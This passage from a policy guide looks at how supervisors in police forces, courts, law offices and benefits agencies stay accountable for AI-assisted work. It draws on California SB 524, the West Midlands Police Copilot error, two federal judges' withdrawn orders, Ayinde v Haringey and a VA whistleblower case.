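
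*California SB 524*, as enacted and reproduced by AGORA, requires each police agency to have a policy under which any report written with AI identifies the program and states prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The policy must also require the officer who prepared the report to sign it, confirming that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. An officer who signs cannot later blame the software for a false statement. Utah passed a law in 2025 with similar rules on disclosure and certification.

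SB 524 requires the agency itself to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it processed. The draft does not count as the officer's statement. If the software wrote that a suspect had reached for a weapon and the officer deleted the sentence, a lawyer could not present it as something the officer said, but could still compare the two versions to see what the officer changed.

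Supervisors can also use these records. If an officer has signed 200 reports without changing a word, a few hours spent comparing some of them with the footage would show whether the software is remarkably good or the officer is not reading the reports. The statute does not require that comparison, and it sets no penalty for an agency that ignores its duties. It also covers only software that drafts reports from recordings or dictation, so a false fact from an ordinary AI search would probably fall outside it.

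### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police in England had that problem in October 2025. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November, and the police advised a local safety group on whether to admit the Israeli club's supporters. On 16 October the group advised that visiting supporters should receive no tickets. After public criticism, it asked the police for a written report so that it could reconsider its advice.

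*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the results of a review by the chief inspector of constabulary for the home secretary. A police force's report of 24 October stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. One member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination".

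The force had a unit for checking intelligence, but some of the material did not go through it. The commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. A more senior commander wrote it, apparently with approval from the top of the force. The chair of the safety group had specifically asked for reliable information.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only one, the imaginary match, to software. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, but according to the Dutch police the only person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the advice. The false match appeared in writing only after the group had first recommended the ban, although he thought the errors would already have been in the commanders' minds. A supervisor who asked for the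 source of each claim could have caught many more of the errors than one who only banned Copilot.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and then a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report, but later corrected this in a letter to the committee. On 14 January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in him. She quoted the inspector's finding that the force had not applied "the necessary strategic oversight", including at the most senior levels (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026). She could not dismiss him, because that power belongs to the local police and crime commissioner. Guildford retired two days later (Biddle and Pollard, *Local UK police chief retires amid Maccabi fan ban row*, 2026).

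He retired because of political pressure, not because he was found liable. The police complaints body, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is still investigating him and four others. In an August update, the IOPC (2026) said that Guildford may have failed to ensure the report was properly scrutinised, and that a staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It is treating both allegations, and those against one senior officer, as possible gross misconduct. At that point it had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and no outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026.

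A police misconduct panel can still find gross misconduct by a former officer and bar that person from police work, whereas the Australian government could not penalise the Robodebt officials who had already left.

The inspectorate's final report in September recommended that chief constables apply strong quality checks to any intelligence or risk assessment that AI helped to produce. The inspectorate also wanted members of safety groups to declare their use of AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). With such a declaration, Guildford would have known what to ask before he answered Parliament's questions.

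### Two judges and their staff

Judges supervise staff too. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. That summer Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, ruled in a securities case. Errors in the two orders included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and invented quotations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the mistakes.

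A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's order, and an intern used ChatGPT for research in Neals's case without permission or disclosure. Neither draft went through the judge's usual review before release. Neals called this "human error", according to TribLive. That is fair, because a judge who signs an order is responsible for it, whoever wrote the draft.

Judge Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of each case it cites. Judge Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft rulings and introduced several levels of review. Wingate's printouts are the better safeguard against invented cases, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. They work even if someone hides their use of AI, whereas a ban depends on people obeying it, and the intern had already acted without permission.

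The federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), the guidance recommends independently verifying everything AI produces, and reminds users and those who approve the use of AI that they are accountable for the work. It does not create a right to damages, and judicial immunity would block such a claim against either judge anyway.

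### The duty to react

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) explains what English judges expect of the heads of legal offices. Frederick Ayinde had challenged a London council's refusal to house him temporarily. His trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. The judges did not decide whether she had, but they thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it.

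Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre that had hired the barrister, had not checked her citations because it never occurred to him that a barrister would cite imaginary cases. The council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later he wrote again that they did not exist. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and Amadigwe approved it after changing "I" and "me" to "we".

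The judges found no reason to suspect that Amadigwe had deliberately misled the court, but held that he had responded inadequately to a clear warning. They referred him to the solicitors' regulator, though a referral is not a finding of misconduct. They cleared the paralegal who had sent the reply, because she had passed every question to her supervisor and followed his instructions. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

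The judges heard a second case at the same time, in which a solicitor had filed legal research that his client had done using AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The judges compared relying on someone else's AI research to relying on a trainee's work, for which the lawyer remains responsible.

There was already plenty of professional guidance, and the High Court held that issuing more would not be enough by itself. It said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must now take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone understands and follows the rules when using AI. In future cases of this kind, judges may ask whether these managers have done so.

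This ruling binds lawyers, including those who run a public body's legal department. A benefits manager has no comparable regulator, and English judges have not announced an equivalent duty for one. But the distinction between Amadigwe's conduct before and after the letter is useful for other supervisors too. They can often trust a qualified colleague until they receive a warning, but then they have to check the work.

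### The employee who tested the tool

Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired a technologist in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The VA had an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour costs. The technologist tested it and told his supervisor in March 2021 that its predictions were wrong. In a larger analysis of 716,000 claims, he found that the tool slowed decisions by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

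The VA allowed the technologist to publish a blog post about this in April. It then began using a new version of the tool without changing the part that made the predictions, and in May he complained to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool because it probably did not shorten waiting times, one day after the chief technology officer had recommended ending the technologist's contract. The technologist lost his job on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

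The board that hears federal employment disputes dismissed his complaint without deciding whether the VA had retaliated. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal on 22 September 2026. It held that his disclosures were detailed enough to support an allegation of gross mismanagement, and federal law protects employees who report such mismanagement. He still has to show that his warnings contributed to the decision to remove him, and the VA can still win by proving that it would have removed him anyway. The timing supports his claim but does not prove the officer's motive.

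A concurring opinion cautioned that the ruling should not discourage agencies from experimenting. That concern is reasonable, because a tool's failure in a trial is not evidence of bad management. The complaint here, however, was that managers resumed using the same predictions after someone had shown them the data. If the board finds retaliation, the consequences can go beyond compensation, since federal law provides for suspending or removing supervisors who punish whistleblowers.

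Such warnings continued in July 2026, when a member of Congress said that some VA employees were reporting incorrect information from claims-processing tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The reports may be wrong, but a manager who has heard them can no longer say that nobody raised the problem.

### Before adoption, in daily use and after an error

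No country imposes all of the following duties, but a supervisor who meets them will be in a good position in most. Before adopting a fraud tool, the supervisor tests it on old cases with known answers and compares its errors across groups. The equality duty in *Bridges* supports this in Britain, and many public bodies in the EU will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The supervisor also writes down who confirms each match, which nobody had done in San Francisco when police stopped Denise Green. Training staff to recognise the tool's typical mistakes follows from the AI Act, and is also the best defence for American cities and counties against a claim based on *Canton*.

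Supervisors should set the daily quota by testing how long a proper review takes. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to compare two sets of records, a seven-hour day allows at most 21 files, and a supervisor who sets a target of 60 is in effect telling staff to skip the comparison. Such a target is hard to defend under either the AI Act's requirement to support human overseers or the British test of meaningful human involvement.

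Once a tool is in daily use, the supervisor has staff declare any AI they used and attach the source for each important fact. SB 524 requires the declaration for police reports, and a lawyer's duty to check citations leads to much the same practice. Regularly auditing approved cases, as well as checking override rates, is a practical way to meet the AI Act's monitoring duty. Staff also need to be able to report problems to someone who did not choose the tool, because a manager whose project depends on it has a reason to dismiss bad news. American whistleblower law protects employees who report problems, but it does not require the manager to agree with them.

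After an error, the supervisor's first job is to stop the tool from repeating it, by suspending it or by having staff decide the affected cases without it. The AI Act will require suspension where the risk is serious enough. In the United States, continuing to use the tool unchanged would give the next claimant evidence of deliberate indifference. The supervisor then looks for other people with the same problem. In the invented case, that means everyone whose records the software may have mixed with those of someone with the same name. Under the GDPR, the agency must correct the data and normally also tell anyone who received the wrong version from it, such as a housing office or the police.

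The supervisor should also preserve the logs and drafts before anyone alters or deletes them, and find out what happened before giving an account to a court or an inquiry. In England, an agency facing judicial review needs to do both to meet its duty of candour. Guildford's answer to Parliament shows why the supervisor should ask the person who did the search what happened.
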